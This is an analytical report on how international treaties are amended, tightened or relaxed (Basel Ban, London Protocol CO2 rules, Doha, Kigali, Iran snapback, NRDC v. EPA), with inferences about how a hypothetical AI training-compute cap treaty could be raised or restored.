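A state can stay out of an amendment that needs ratification by doing nothing, whereas a state that objects to a South Pacific fisheries decision must give reasons and offer an alternative. If enough states do nothing, the amendment takes effect for nobody. Two treaties on waste, the Basel Convention and the London Protocol, have changed some of their rules through amendments that need ratification and others through annexes with an opt-out. The London Protocol's two changes on carbon dioxide are especially useful evidence because they relax rules, while the other amendments compared here tighten them.

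### How a ratification threshold works

How long an amendment takes to enter into force depends heavily on the number or share of parties that must ratify it.

Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, and each party that has not yet ratified an amendment has an 8 percent chance of doing so in any year. After t years, the expected share of parties that have ratified is 1 − 0.92^t. That share would reach one tenth after about 1.3 years, two thirds after about 13 years and three quarters after about 17. If every party had to ratify, it would take about 60 years. Real amendments can take longer, because some states never intend to ratify.

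If an amendment needs ratification by three quarters of a treaty's parties, the number required rises as new states join, unless the treaty counts only the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted.

### The Basel Ban from 1995 to 2019

The Basel Convention of 1989 lets parties export hazardous waste only if the importing state has consented in writing. In 1994 the parties decided that rich countries should stop sending such waste to poorer ones altogether. Because governments disagreed about whether such a decision was binding, the parties adopted the ban again in September 1995 as an amendment to the convention.

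The Ban Amendment forbids members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the European Community and Liechtenstein to export hazardous waste to all other countries for final disposal, and gave them until 31 December 1997 to phase out exports for recycling, according to the text in BIR's *UN receives last ratification from Croatia for Basel ban amendment*. The amendment became law almost 22 years after that deadline.

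Article 17(5) of the convention requires ratification by "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them". This wording is muddled, since the parties that accept an amendment are the ones that ratify it. Governments argued over two readings:

- Under the *current-time* reading, three quarters of all the parties at the time of counting had to ratify. The UN's legal office favoured this reading, because the Secretary-General normally counts this way when a treaty is unclear.
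- Under the *fixed-time* reading, three quarters of the states that were parties in 1995 had to ratify.

The convention had about 90 parties in 1995 and 187 in 2019. The fixed-time reading therefore required roughly 68 ratifications throughout, while the number required under the current-time reading had risen to 141 by 2019. The advantage of current-time counting is that a change needs broad support among the treaty's current members. But it also lets states that had no part in adopting an amendment delay it by joining the treaty and not ratifying the amendment.

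The parties agreed on the fixed-time reading in October 2011, at their meeting in Cartagena, Colombia. They limited this reading to the Basel Convention and noted that it did not compel any party to ratify the ban.

Even then, the amendment took another eight years to reach the threshold. Croatia supplied the last ratification needed on 6 September 2019, and the ban entered into force 90 days later, on 5 December. Croatia's ratification was the 97th, according to Basel Action Network's *Global Ban on Exporting Hazardous Waste to Developing Countries Becomes Law* (2019). About 30 of the 97 must have come from states that joined the convention after 1995, whose ratifications did not count towards the threshold. Under the current-time reading, the amendment would still have been 44 ratifications short.

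The ban binds only the states that ratified it. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) listed ten large states that had not: Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Seven of them are OECD members, whose exports the ban was meant to stop. The United States is not a party to the convention.

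The delay mattered less than it might seem from these dates. Many developed countries had already banned the exports under their own law, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent waste dumping* (2019). A government can usually apply a stricter limit at home before the amendment takes effect, but applying a looser one early would break the existing rule.

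### Plastic waste through the annexes

In May 2019, while the ban still lacked enough ratifications to take effect, the Basel parties changed three of the convention's annexes to control more plastic waste. Under Article 18, a change to an annex binds every party six months after the official notice, except those that declare in time that they cannot accept it. The new rules applied from 1 January 2021, about 20 months after adoption. They require exporters of most mixed or contaminated plastic waste to get the importing country's consent first. Because a party may opt out, *The Convention*, published by the Basel Convention, separately lists the parties that these changes bind.

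Both Basel changes tightened the treaty, but the plastic waste changes took 20 months to take effect and the ban took 24 years. The difference in procedure probably explains much, but not all, of the gap. The plastic waste changes extended an existing consent system to more materials. The ban went further because it stopped trade even when the importing country wanted the waste, which may help explain why India and Brazil, both potential importers, stayed out.

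### Carbon dioxide under the seabed: two relaxations

The London Protocol of 1996 bans dumping at sea, except for a short list of materials in an annex, so adding a material to the list relaxes the ban. On 2 November 2006 the parties added carbon dioxide captured for storage in rock under the seabed. Changes to this annex take effect after 100 days for every party that hasn't declared it can't accept them, so the new rule was in force by 10 February 2007.

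But Article 6, part of the protocol's main text, still banned exports, so a country could store carbon dioxide under its own seabed but not ship it to a neighbour. Norton Rose Fulbright's *CCS update* explains that two thirds of the parties must ratify the 2009 amendment to lift that ban. Seventeen years after its adoption, the amendment is still not in force.

By November 2025, 15 of the London Protocol's 55 parties had accepted the amendment to Article 6, which needed 37 acceptances to take effect, according to Dixon's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025). Japan became the 16th that December. The total was still 16 in August 2026, according to the Dutch government's official status list, *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*. Germany should be next, because its parliament approved the amendment in March 2026, according to Zero Emissions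 Platform's *From barrier to enabler* (2026).

The pace has increased. Six states accepted the amendment in the first ten years, and ten have accepted it since, including four in 2025. Even at four a year, the remaining 21 acceptances would take more than five years, and the number needed will rise if more states join the protocol.

Most of the delay seems to come from inertia rather than opposition. Only a few countries have had plans to ship carbon dioxide abroad, and the others gain little from putting the amendment through their legislatures. Their silence counted as consent under the annex procedure in 2006, but when an amendment needs ratification, silence has the same effect as refusal.

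Ratification has been no faster for an amendment that tightens the same treaty. The amendment, adopted in 2013, would ban marine geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the ocean, such as fertilising it to absorb carbon dioxide) except for research. It also needs 37 acceptances, and had nine by November 2025. Meanwhile, companies have begun developing new techniques that it does not cover. Dixon reports that the parties are debating whether they can amend the amendment before it enters into force.

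We infer that a training treaty could face the same problem. If parties adopted a higher cap with conditions based on the safeguards available at the time, those conditions could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

### Provisional application

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply a treaty *provisionally*, which means acting on it before it enters into force. Norway proposed this for the 2009 amendment with support from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and the parties adopted a resolution in 2019. A party that wants to use the amendment early takes three steps:

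1. It deposits a declaration that it will apply the amendment provisionally.
2. It makes an agreement or arrangement with the other country, which settles who is responsible for permits.
3. It notifies the International Maritime Organization, which keeps the protocol's records.

The resolution covers only parties that have deposited a declaration (IEAGHG, *The Adopted Provisional Application of the London Protocol's CCS Export Amendment*, 2020). Twelve had done so by November 2025, while Iran, Estonia and Croatia had accepted the amendment but had not made the declaration. By then there were ten agreements between pairs of countries, seven of them involving Norway. Norway's Northern Lights storage project had also begun operating, and Dixon credits this to provisional application. Japan has applied the amendment provisionally since 19 January 2026.

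 This arrangement raises the holdout problem again, because an exporting country could still owe the old export ban to the 42 parties not known to apply the amendment provisionally. The 2019 resolution probably answers this, since a party that joined in allowing provisional application could hardly complain when others used it. The answer is weaker against a state that was absent or that joined the protocol later. (This is an inference, and no court has considered the point.)

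Provisional application could have a larger effect in a training treaty, though this is again an inference. If the parties adopted a cap of 10^25 FLOP and let willing states apply it at once, those states could train above the old cap of 10^24 before the amendment was ratified. Under Article 25, a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. It would then have to stop training above 10^24, but it would still have the models it had already trained. Drafters who want ratification to slow a relaxation would have to rule out provisional application in the treaty.

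### Doha and Kigali

Two amendments to other environmental treaties show how much the ratification threshold matters. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol set developed countries' greenhouse gas limits for 2013 to 2020. The parties adopted it in December 2012, but three quarters of them, or 144 of 192, had to ratify it before it could take effect. They reached that number in October 2020, and the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Most of the ratifications had to come from developing countries, for which it set no limits.

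The Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, needed ratification by only 20 parties, about a tenth of the total. The parties adopted it in October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. States also have a reason to ratify it, because from 2033 states that have ratified it must stop trading HFCs with those that haven't.

| Change | Direction | What it needed | Adopted | In force |
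|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Ban | Tightening | Ratification by three quarters of the 1995 parties | September 1995 | December 2019 |
| Basel plastic waste | Tightening | Annex change with an opt-out | May 2019 | Rules applied from January 2021 |
| London carbon storage | Relaxation | Annex change with an opt-out | November 2006 | February 2007 |
| London carbon dioxide export | Relaxation | Ratification by two thirds of current parties | October 2009 | No; 13 parties known to apply it provisionally |
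| London geoengineering | Tightening | Ratification by two thirds of current parties | October 2013 | No |
| Doha | Tightening | Ratification by three quarters of the parties | December 2012 | December 2020 |
| Kigali | Tightening | Ratification by 20 parties | October 2016 | January 2019 |

A low threshold works well for a tightening, because the first states to ratify can start and others can follow. It does less for a relaxation, because under the default rules the first states to ratify would still owe the old limit to all the others. A temporary relaxation could also suffer the fate of the Doha limits. If the parties to a training treaty allowed larger runs for three years and ratification took four, the permission would expire before anyone could use it. (Both points are inferences.)

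### Opting in and opting out

These cases suggest that fewer states take part when they have to act to join than when they have to act to stay out. *Treaty Options* (Galbraith 2013) tested this on a larger set of treaties. Some of them let a state opt in to having the International Court of Justice settle disputes under the treaty, while others give the court that power unless a state opts out. The legal result is similar, so a government that simply weighed advantages and disadvantages should usually make the same choice under either clause.

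According to Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, about 80 percent of governments accepted the court's jurisdiction when it applied unless they opted out, but only a small percentage did when they had to opt in. Under the UN climate convention, only the Netherlands had opted in. Galbraith attributes the pattern to how a treaty frames the choice, since people tend to favour whatever option they see as the default.

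This was a comparison of existing treaties, not an experiment, so the two groups may differ in other ways. ELAC (2023), a report from an Oxford institute on law and armed conflict, gives reason to suspect they do. Among the 239 treaties it examined, all deposited with the UN Secretary-General, the share giving the court some form of compulsory jurisdiction fell from 54 percent for treaties of the 1960s to 20 percent for those of the 1970s, when many developing and socialist states distrusted the court. Negotiators who met such resistance may have offered an opt-in clause as a compromise. Few states would then have accepted the court's jurisdiction, whatever the default.

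States may also stay silent for reasons other than psychology. ELAC suggests that some smaller states accept the court's general jurisdiction without reservations partly because they lack the legal staff to decide which reservations they need. Van Aaken (2014), in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, agrees that opt-out systems generally draw more participation but warns against assuming that states behave like individuals in a laboratory. Advisers and group discussion can weaken or strengthen a bias.

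Governments seem to think that the default matters. The UN Secretariat once suggested that certain treaties could enter into force automatically for every state that had not voted against them or opted out. Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* notes that states objected strongly.

The default would probably matter less for a training cap than for a clause on settling disputes. A government can easily ignore a dispute clause because it may never appear before the court, but a state with large AI developers would notice a tenfold increase in the cap and make a deliberate choice. The default would have more effect on the treaty's other members, whose silence could still determine whether the change reached its threshold (an inference).

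### What non-ratification does to later bargaining

States can also get better terms by refusing to ratify. China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries too little money and technology. They joined soon after the London Amendment created the Protocol's fund.

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, looked for this pattern in 371 environmental treaties signed between 1945 and 2015. They used event-history analysis, which estimates how quickly an event happens and what makes it more likely. The event was a new amendment or protocol, timed from the treaty's signature or its previous change. They measured non-ratification as the share of a treaty's original signatories that had not ratified it as of one year earlier.

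They found that treaties changed more often when a larger share of their signatories had not ratified them. The rate of change was 26 to 42 times higher for a treaty that none of its signatories had ratified than for one that all of them had. A typical comparison would show a smaller difference. If the effect is the same across the whole range, a treaty that 80 percent of its signatories had ratified would change about 40 percent more often than one that 90 percent had ratified.

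Laurens and colleagues measured ratification of the original treaty, not of its amendments, and did not measure how long adopted changes took to enter into force, so their finding doesn't show that ratification requirements help amendments take effect. They also did not separate relaxations from tightenings. But the finding fits the view that parties reopen a treaty to win over states that have stayed out. In a training treaty, a state with large AI developers could withhold ratification until the others promised a higher cap, though this is an inference.

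### Did the procedure cause the delay?

Disagreement may slow a change and also lead governments to choose the slower route of ratification. The Basel Ban fits this explanation, since the parties turned to an amendment partly because they disputed whether their 1994 decision was binding. Opponents can also push for ratification to delay a change, as some governments apparently did with the Net-Zero Framework for shipping.

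The two London Protocol changes are less open to this objection. The 2009 change needed ratification because the drafters had put the export ban in Article 6 in 1996, not because the parties chose a slower route for carbon dioxide exports. Both changes relaxed the treaty for the same technology, and the parties adopted them within three years of each other. The earlier one took effect in 100 days, while the 2009 change still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force.

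The comparison is still imperfect, because exporting waste raises questions of responsibility that storing it at home does not, and fewer countries needed the export rule. A single pair also can't show how large the effect of procedure usually is. But it suggests that where drafters put a limit can determine how quickly the parties can relax it years later. The drafters of a training treaty would have to choose where to put the cap before anyone knew how controversial raising it from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would be. They would also need to check every related clause. If they put the cap in an annex but left a ban on supplying chips for larger runs in the main text, the parties could raise the cap within months and still wait years before anyone could lawfully supply the chips to use it (an inference).

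## How domestic law affects a relaxation

A relaxation changes states' obligations to one another, but it does not itself change the domestic law that binds developers. If a country has banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the treaty cap rises to 10^25, the ban stays in force until the country's own authorities change it. The country can keep the ban without breaching the treaty, because the higher cap permits larger runs but does not require countries to allow them.

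Slow domestic procedures cause more legal trouble when parties tighten a rule than when they relax one. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so a country may be in breach if its parliament has not yet enacted a lower cap. A delay in enacting a higher cap only makes the country's developers wait while foreign ones go ahead.

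### NRDC v. EPA

A US court considered how a relaxation enters national law in a case about methyl bromide. The Montreal parties had attached conditions to the exemption they gave the United States for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for ignoring them. In its August 2006 ruling, the D.C. Circuit described three complaints:

- EPA allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production and consumption without subtracting the stocks that already existed.
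- It let people without a critical use draw on those stocks.
- It approved the full 8,942 tonnes of critical uses without checking again whether users could manage with less.

The Clean Air Act allows EPA to exempt methyl bromide only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the Protocol leaves the size of each exemption to the parties' later decisions. NRDC argued that those decisions therefore limited EPA's powers under US law. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the decisions' other terms only encouraged good practice.

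The court held that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, so no federal court could enforce them. It did not decide whether EPA had met the conditions. The Protocol does not mention conditions on the exemption, so in the court's view the decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting it. The judges called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree", which courts seldom enforce even in ordinary contracts. They also noted that the parties had met again after EPA's rule took effect and had neither criticised the United States nor begun non-compliance proceedings.

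The court also worried that treating the decisions as law might be unconstitutional, because Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. It avoided ruling on this by reading the Act and the Protocol as creating "an ongoing international political commitment". One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was "precise and limited". The court also left room for Congress to act, since it said that later agreements between the parties are not US law "without congressional action".

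The exemption therefore took effect in the United States through EPA's rule, but nobody could enforce its conditions in court. NRDC also challenged the 2007 exemption, and the same court denied its petition in January 2008, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008).

The same could happen under a training treaty, though this is an inference. If the parties permitted one run at 10^25 FLOP on condition that the developer pass safety tests during the run, a US court that followed this ruling would probably not enforce the tests unless Congress or an agency had written them into domestic law.

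### What critics made of the ruling

Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the US delegation at the ozone meetings of 2003 and 2004, argued in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that a decision can bind the United States under international law even if no US court can enforce it, as with appeal rulings at the World Trade Organization. He thought the court had overlooked this possibility when it treated the exemption decisions as either political commitments or law that US courts could enforce. Hollis had never heard anyone suggest that the decisions entirely lacked legal force.

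Hollis also thought the other parties' silence proved little, because they may simply have believed that EPA had complied. If other courts adopted the court's reasoning, they could also treat aviation standards or the whaling halt as mere political commitments.

In a comment on the post, John Knox agreed that the third category exists but doubted that the court could have used it here. The Clean Air Act allows exemptions only if they are consistent with the Protocol. If the decisions bound the United States under the Protocol, an exemption that violated them would arguably violate the Act too, and a court could enforce the Act.

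Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, argues that EPA broke the law. The court had argued that the decisions were not law by imagining a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Cotter replies that the members of that treaty never agreed to regulate speed limits, whereas the Montreal parties had banned methyl bromide and kept the power to grant exceptions. This answers the analogy well, but Cotter also relies on the Protocol's statement that certain decisions "shall be binding on all Parties". That statement refers to adjustments, and both NRDC and EPA had agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments.

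Commentators also disagreed about how much the court had decided. Julian Ku, whose work the court cited, wrote in Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006) that the court had rejected what it suggested would be an impermissible delegation. But the judges said they did not need to settle the constitutional question. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2007), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, treats the court's remarks on delegation as dicta, which do not bind later courts.

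According to the note, the court did not decide whether the parties could attach conditions to an exemption. NRDC argued that they could, while the United States argued that they could only grant or refuse one. The drafters of a training treaty could avoid this dispute by expressly allowing conditions and treating a run that breaks them as a run above the cap (again an inference).

### Fixed and moving references

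The Clean Air Act refers to the Montreal Protocol in two ways. Its general definition of the Protocol is a *moving reference*, which follows the treaty as it changes. It includes any adjustments that the parties adopt and any amendments that have entered into force.

For methyl bromide, Congress used a *fixed reference*, which ties national law to the treaty as it stood on a particular day. After the parties set the 2005 end date, Congress told EPA to phase out the chemical on a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule as of 21 October 1998.

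If the parties had later changed the 2005 date to 2003, EPA could not have followed, because its schedule would have been stricter than the one Congress had fixed. If they had instead changed it to 2008, EPA would still have had to end production in 2005 to comply with the 1998 schedule. EPA would have needed a new statute to follow either change. The words "not more stringent" suggest that Congress was mainly worried about a tightening, but the fixed date also blocks a relaxation.

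Although the Act refers to the Protocol as adjusted over time, not every relaxation takes effect in US law. Section 614(b) provides that if the Act and the Protocol conflict, "the more stringent provision shall govern". An adjustment that lowered a limit below the Act's figure would therefore apply, but if an adjustment raised the limit above that figure, the Act's limit would stay in place until Congress changed it.

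The D.C. Circuit did not have to test the moving reference, because the exemption decisions were not adjustments. Knox asked what a court would do with an adjustment. The court could hardly call it a political commitment, because the Protocol makes adjustments binding. But if the court enforced the adjustment as US law, it would face the same objection to lawmaking by an international body.

The choice of reference would matter in a training treaty too. If a national statute banned runs "above the treaty's current cap", the ban would loosen when the cap rose. A statute that banned runs "above 10^24 FLOP" would not change. A cautious legislature could use a fixed figure to keep the decision for itself, but it would restrain only developers under its own laws, so it would have the same weakness as an opt-out. (These are inferences.)

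### A US rule on accepting arms limits

US law makes some limits harder to accept than to give up. Section 2573(b), in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, bars any action that would oblige the United States to "reduce or limit" its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or further legislation. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

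The rule does not mention removing a limit, so a president who agreed to raise or end one would not need Congress's approval under this section, although another statute might require it. Before Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994, the rule covered any obligation to disarm or to reduce or limit forces.

It is unclear whether the section would apply to a training cap, since an AI model is not obviously an armament. A cap on commercial training alone probably falls outside it, but one that also limited the Defense Department's own models would be more closely connected to armaments. If the section did apply, the president would need approval from the Senate or Congress to accept a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but not to vote to raise it to 10^25.

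A later vote to return to 10^24 would limit the United States again. The government could argue that the Senate approved the voting procedure when it approved the treaty. Opponents could cite the D.C. Circuit's concern about treaty changes that bypass the Senate. The Senate could prevent this dispute by stating, when it approves the treaty, which later changes it accepts. These points are inferences, and no court has applied the section to AI.

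### Who may stay silent on a country's behalf

When silence counts as accepting a treaty change, each country's own law determines who must approve that silence. National rules differ considerably.

**United Kingdom.** Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can vote repeatedly to delay ratification. The Act defines ratification by formal steps, such as depositing an instrument of acceptance. If a treaty change binds every country that doesn't opt out, the government can accept it by staying silent, which involves none of these steps and so doesn't require laying the change before Parliament. But the change does not alter British law. If a statute banned large training runs, ministers could accept a higher treaty cap without Parliament but could not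 lift the ban unless the statute gave them that power.

**Germany.** Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires a federal law for treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation. Whether parliament must approve depends on what the treaty covers, so the government cannot avoid this step by not objecting to a change. Germany therefore rejected the 2024 health amendments until its parliament had acted. For some technical treaties, such as those on shipping, parliament has authorised a ministry in advance to bring later changes into effect by ordinance. A relaxation might need less approval than a tightening because it gives Germany no new duty, though this is an inference.

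**European Union.** Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council adopts the EU's position before a treaty body votes on a decision with legal effects. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, as it did before the cannabis vote. The EU must still separately change any of its laws that contain the old limit, either through new legislation or through a power that the legislators have delegated to the European Commission.

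**China.** Under the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the country's law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee decides whether to ratify political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and treaties whose parties have agreed that they need ratification. The committee acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. The State Council, China's cabinet, decides whether to accept treaties that contain an acceptance clause. Under Article 19, amendments follow the same procedure as the original treaty, with any necessary adaptations.

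The Chinese law has no express rule on accepting a treaty change by silence. If the Standing Committee had ratified a training treaty, Article 19 suggests that it should also approve a higher cap before the deadline for objecting. The government could argue that changing an annex through a procedure the Standing Committee had already approved is not an amendment under Article 19, and the text does not settle whether it is.

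Chinese regulations in force since 1 January 2023 list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee and require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). They also set time limits for steps such as submitting a treaty to the State Council for review, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022).

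A treaty that capped AI training would almost certainly involve vital national interests, so in China the most important approval might come from the Party leadership. China could then move faster than a country whose parliament has to debate and pass a law, but other governments would find it harder to follow its progress toward approval (an inference).

### The debate over lawmaking without consent

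Legal scholars disagree about whether an international body should be able to change a state's obligations without its new consent. Helfer's article on nonconsensual lawmaking describes a trade-off between letting states whose participation matters stay out of a rule and binding them without their consent, which gives them more reason to disobey. Helfer argues that this trade-off disappears for some problems, because states have their own reasons to comply once the rule exists, but thinks that lawmaking without consent should remain rare for others.

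Andrew Guzman's *Against Consent* (2012) argues that international law relies too much on consent. When every state must agree, any one of them can block a change that would benefit nearly everyone. Guzman would give a larger role to international organisations and non-binding rules.

In *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003), Curtis Bradley proposes that US courts presume that decisions of international bodies have no direct effect in domestic law. Congress would then decide whether to implement them. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit reached a similar result for the ozone decisions, but went further by calling them political commitments.

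Hollis defended consent as the foundation of treaties in *Why State Consent Still Matters* (2005). But Hollis also accepts that a state can consent to a treaty under which later decisions bind it, as Hollis's criticism of *NRDC v. EPA* shows. This view is compatible with Bradley's proposal, since Hollis discusses what binds a state internationally and Bradley discusses what its courts should enforce.

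The sharper disagreement is over whether the status quo deserves protection. Guzman's argument is strongest when a problem goes unsolved because a few states refuse new duties. If the status quo is a halt on dangerous training, a consent requirement lets a few states preserve a safeguard. Someone could therefore consistently support cutting greenhouse gas emissions by majority vote but oppose lifting a training halt that way.

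Helfer's worry about disobedience also changes when parties relax a rule, because an outvoted state has no new duty to disobey. The greater risk is that it leaves the treaty. (Both applications are inferences.)

David Livshiz, another commenter on Hollis's post, pointed out that the public can lose the protections of domestic administrative law when governments move regulatory decisions to an international body. State consent does not address that loss. Livshiz suggested similar rules for international negotiations. In the United States, EPA had to publish its methyl bromide proposal and take comments, including from NRDC. People who would bear the risk of a higher training cap would have no chance to comment at a treaty meeting unless the parties created one.

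### When one country can act faster than another

Suppose countries A and B both vote to raise the treaty cap on training runs from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. A banned runs above the old cap by executive order, which its president can revoke in a day. B banned them by statute, and its parliament takes 15 months to change the law after receiving official notice of the new cap. Germany's parliament took that long to approve the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations after the WHO gave notice of them.

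If A has 5,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 2 × 10^18 a second. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days. The number of runs A can finish before B may start one depends on how long the treaty makes everyone wait.

| Treaty's waiting period after notice | B's remaining delay | Runs A can finish first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 7 |
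| 6 months | 9 months | 4 |
| 12 months | 3 months | 1 |
| 15 months | None | 0 |

B voted for the higher cap and did not opt out, but it still falls behind. If it expects this, it may vote against a relaxation that it would otherwise support. Its companies may also run their training in A's data centres, unless B's ban covers what they do abroad.

A country that changes its rules through an agency would probably fall between A and B. EPA proposed its methyl bromide rule in August 2004 and issued the final version on 23 December. That was about nine months after the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed on the exemption, and nine days before the ban began.

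B could reduce its delay if its parliament authorized a minister in advance to raise the national cap as far as the treaty allows. Legislators have been willing to delegate a figure of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may change the 10^25 FLOP threshold for extra duties, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Delegating to a minister also avoids most of the D.C. Circuit's concern about international lawmaking, because a domestic official makes the decision. The main drawback is that a minister could raise the cap when parliament no longer wanted that, so parliament would need a similar right to object.

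A moving reference would be faster still, because B's cap would change at the same moment as the treaty's. Section 306A of Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 allows ministers to write regulations that refer to international shipping rules as they change. In the United States, this would raise the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided. The objection seems weaker when the change only lifts a restriction, since no international body is then imposing a duty on citizens, but it returns if the relaxation comes with conditions that developers must meet.

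The treaty could also set a common start date, such as 15 months after notice, and bar all parties from allowing larger runs before then. This would remove A's legal head start whatever B's constitution required. But all parties would have to wait for the slowest expected parliament, and A's developers could buy chips and prepare data in the meantime. If B had already delegated the power to raise its cap, the wait could be much shorter.

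The date a relaxation takes effect should not depend on every party first changing its law, because a party could then block the relaxation by never passing its bill. With a fixed date, a party that missed the deadline would bear the consequences itself.

A long wait would be harmful if the parties later voted to return to 10^24 because the first large runs had gone badly. A could restore its ban in a day, but B might need another statute and breach the treaty while its parliament debated. Even a parliament that wanted to approve every increase itself could authorise a minister to lower the national cap at once, or let the cap fall automatically with the treaty's. (Apart from the existing laws and the ozone dates, these points are inferences.)

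## Fixed terms, extension conferences and sunset clauses

Under a *sunset clause*, an obligation ends on a set date unless the parties renew it, so nobody has to vote for the relaxation. Because the date is known years ahead, a parliament that needs 15 months to change its law can still be ready.

A fixed term means that the states that want to keep a halt need the votes, rather than the states that want to lift it. Suppose 40 states have halted training runs above 10^24 FLOP, lifting or extending the halt takes three quarters of the votes, and every state votes. If 25 want to continue the halt and 15 want to resume training, neither side has 30 votes. An open-ended halt would therefore continue, while a halt with a five-year term would end when the term expired.

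More generally, let q be the share of votes required and s the share of parties that want the halt to continue. The other parties can lift an open-ended halt only if s is at most 1 − q, and supporters can extend an expiring halt only if s is at least q. Between those values, the outcome depends on the *default*, meaning what happens if the parties decide nothing. With a three-quarters rule, the default determines the outcome whenever support for the halt is between 25 and 75 percent. Under a simple majority it matters only in a tie, and under consensus a single refusal is enough to trigger it. The whaling halt had a review date but no expiry date, so its default was to continue.

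### The reverse veto and the sanctions on Iran

A United Nations Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron described a *reverse veto*, in which any permanent member can block the resolution needed to end sanctions that the Council imposed with no end date.

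The Council banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. France, Russia and China later favoured easing the sanctions, but the United States and Britain could block this. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the US-led invasion had overthrown Iraq's government.

A time limit reverses the veto's effect, because a permanent member can then end a measure by vetoing its renewal. The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they continue, but the panel of experts that monitored them had a one-year mandate, and Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. This suggests that a training treaty should not give its inspectors a shorter term than its cap, because the cap could then remain in force without a means of checking it.

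For Iran, negotiators used the default to make sanctions easier to restore. Under Resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015, the Council lifted most of its sanctions in January 2016 as part of a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on continuing the relief instead:

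1. Any of the seven states that had negotiated the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to comply.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions returned.

This is better known as *snapback*. Galbraith, in an article on how the Council's resolutions end, calls it a "trigger termination" and traces a similar idea to Caron.

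France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to continue the relief received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. It failed because it needed nine votes in favour, but France or Britain could have vetoed it even if every other member had supported it. A proposal by Russia and China to postpone the deadline by six months failed by the same margin on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day.

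The three European states also faced a deadline, because their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025. They had offered to delay if Iran let inspectors back in and resumed talks. When a power is about to expire, its holder has a reason to use it even if waiting might otherwise be wiser.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions, calling the European notice invalid and treating the resolution as having expired in October. The United States had tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most Council members held that it no longer had the right to.

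A training treaty could use the same default for a trial relaxation, though this is an inference. The cap could rise from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for two years, then fall back unless the parties renewed the increase. If any party could also end the increase early by giving notice, a cautious state would have protection that an opt-out cannot provide. But any state could then end the trial for reasons unrelated to safety, and models trained during the trial would still exist after it ended.

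### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension conference

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons forever. As a compromise, Article X(2) called for a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods" (quoted in United Nations, 1995).

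Article X(2) of the NPT doesn't require states to ratify a decision to extend the treaty. An amendment needs a majority that includes all five nuclear-armed parties, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Extending the treaty was therefore much easier than changing it. States had agreed to the extension procedure when they joined, so a majority could use it to bind the rest.

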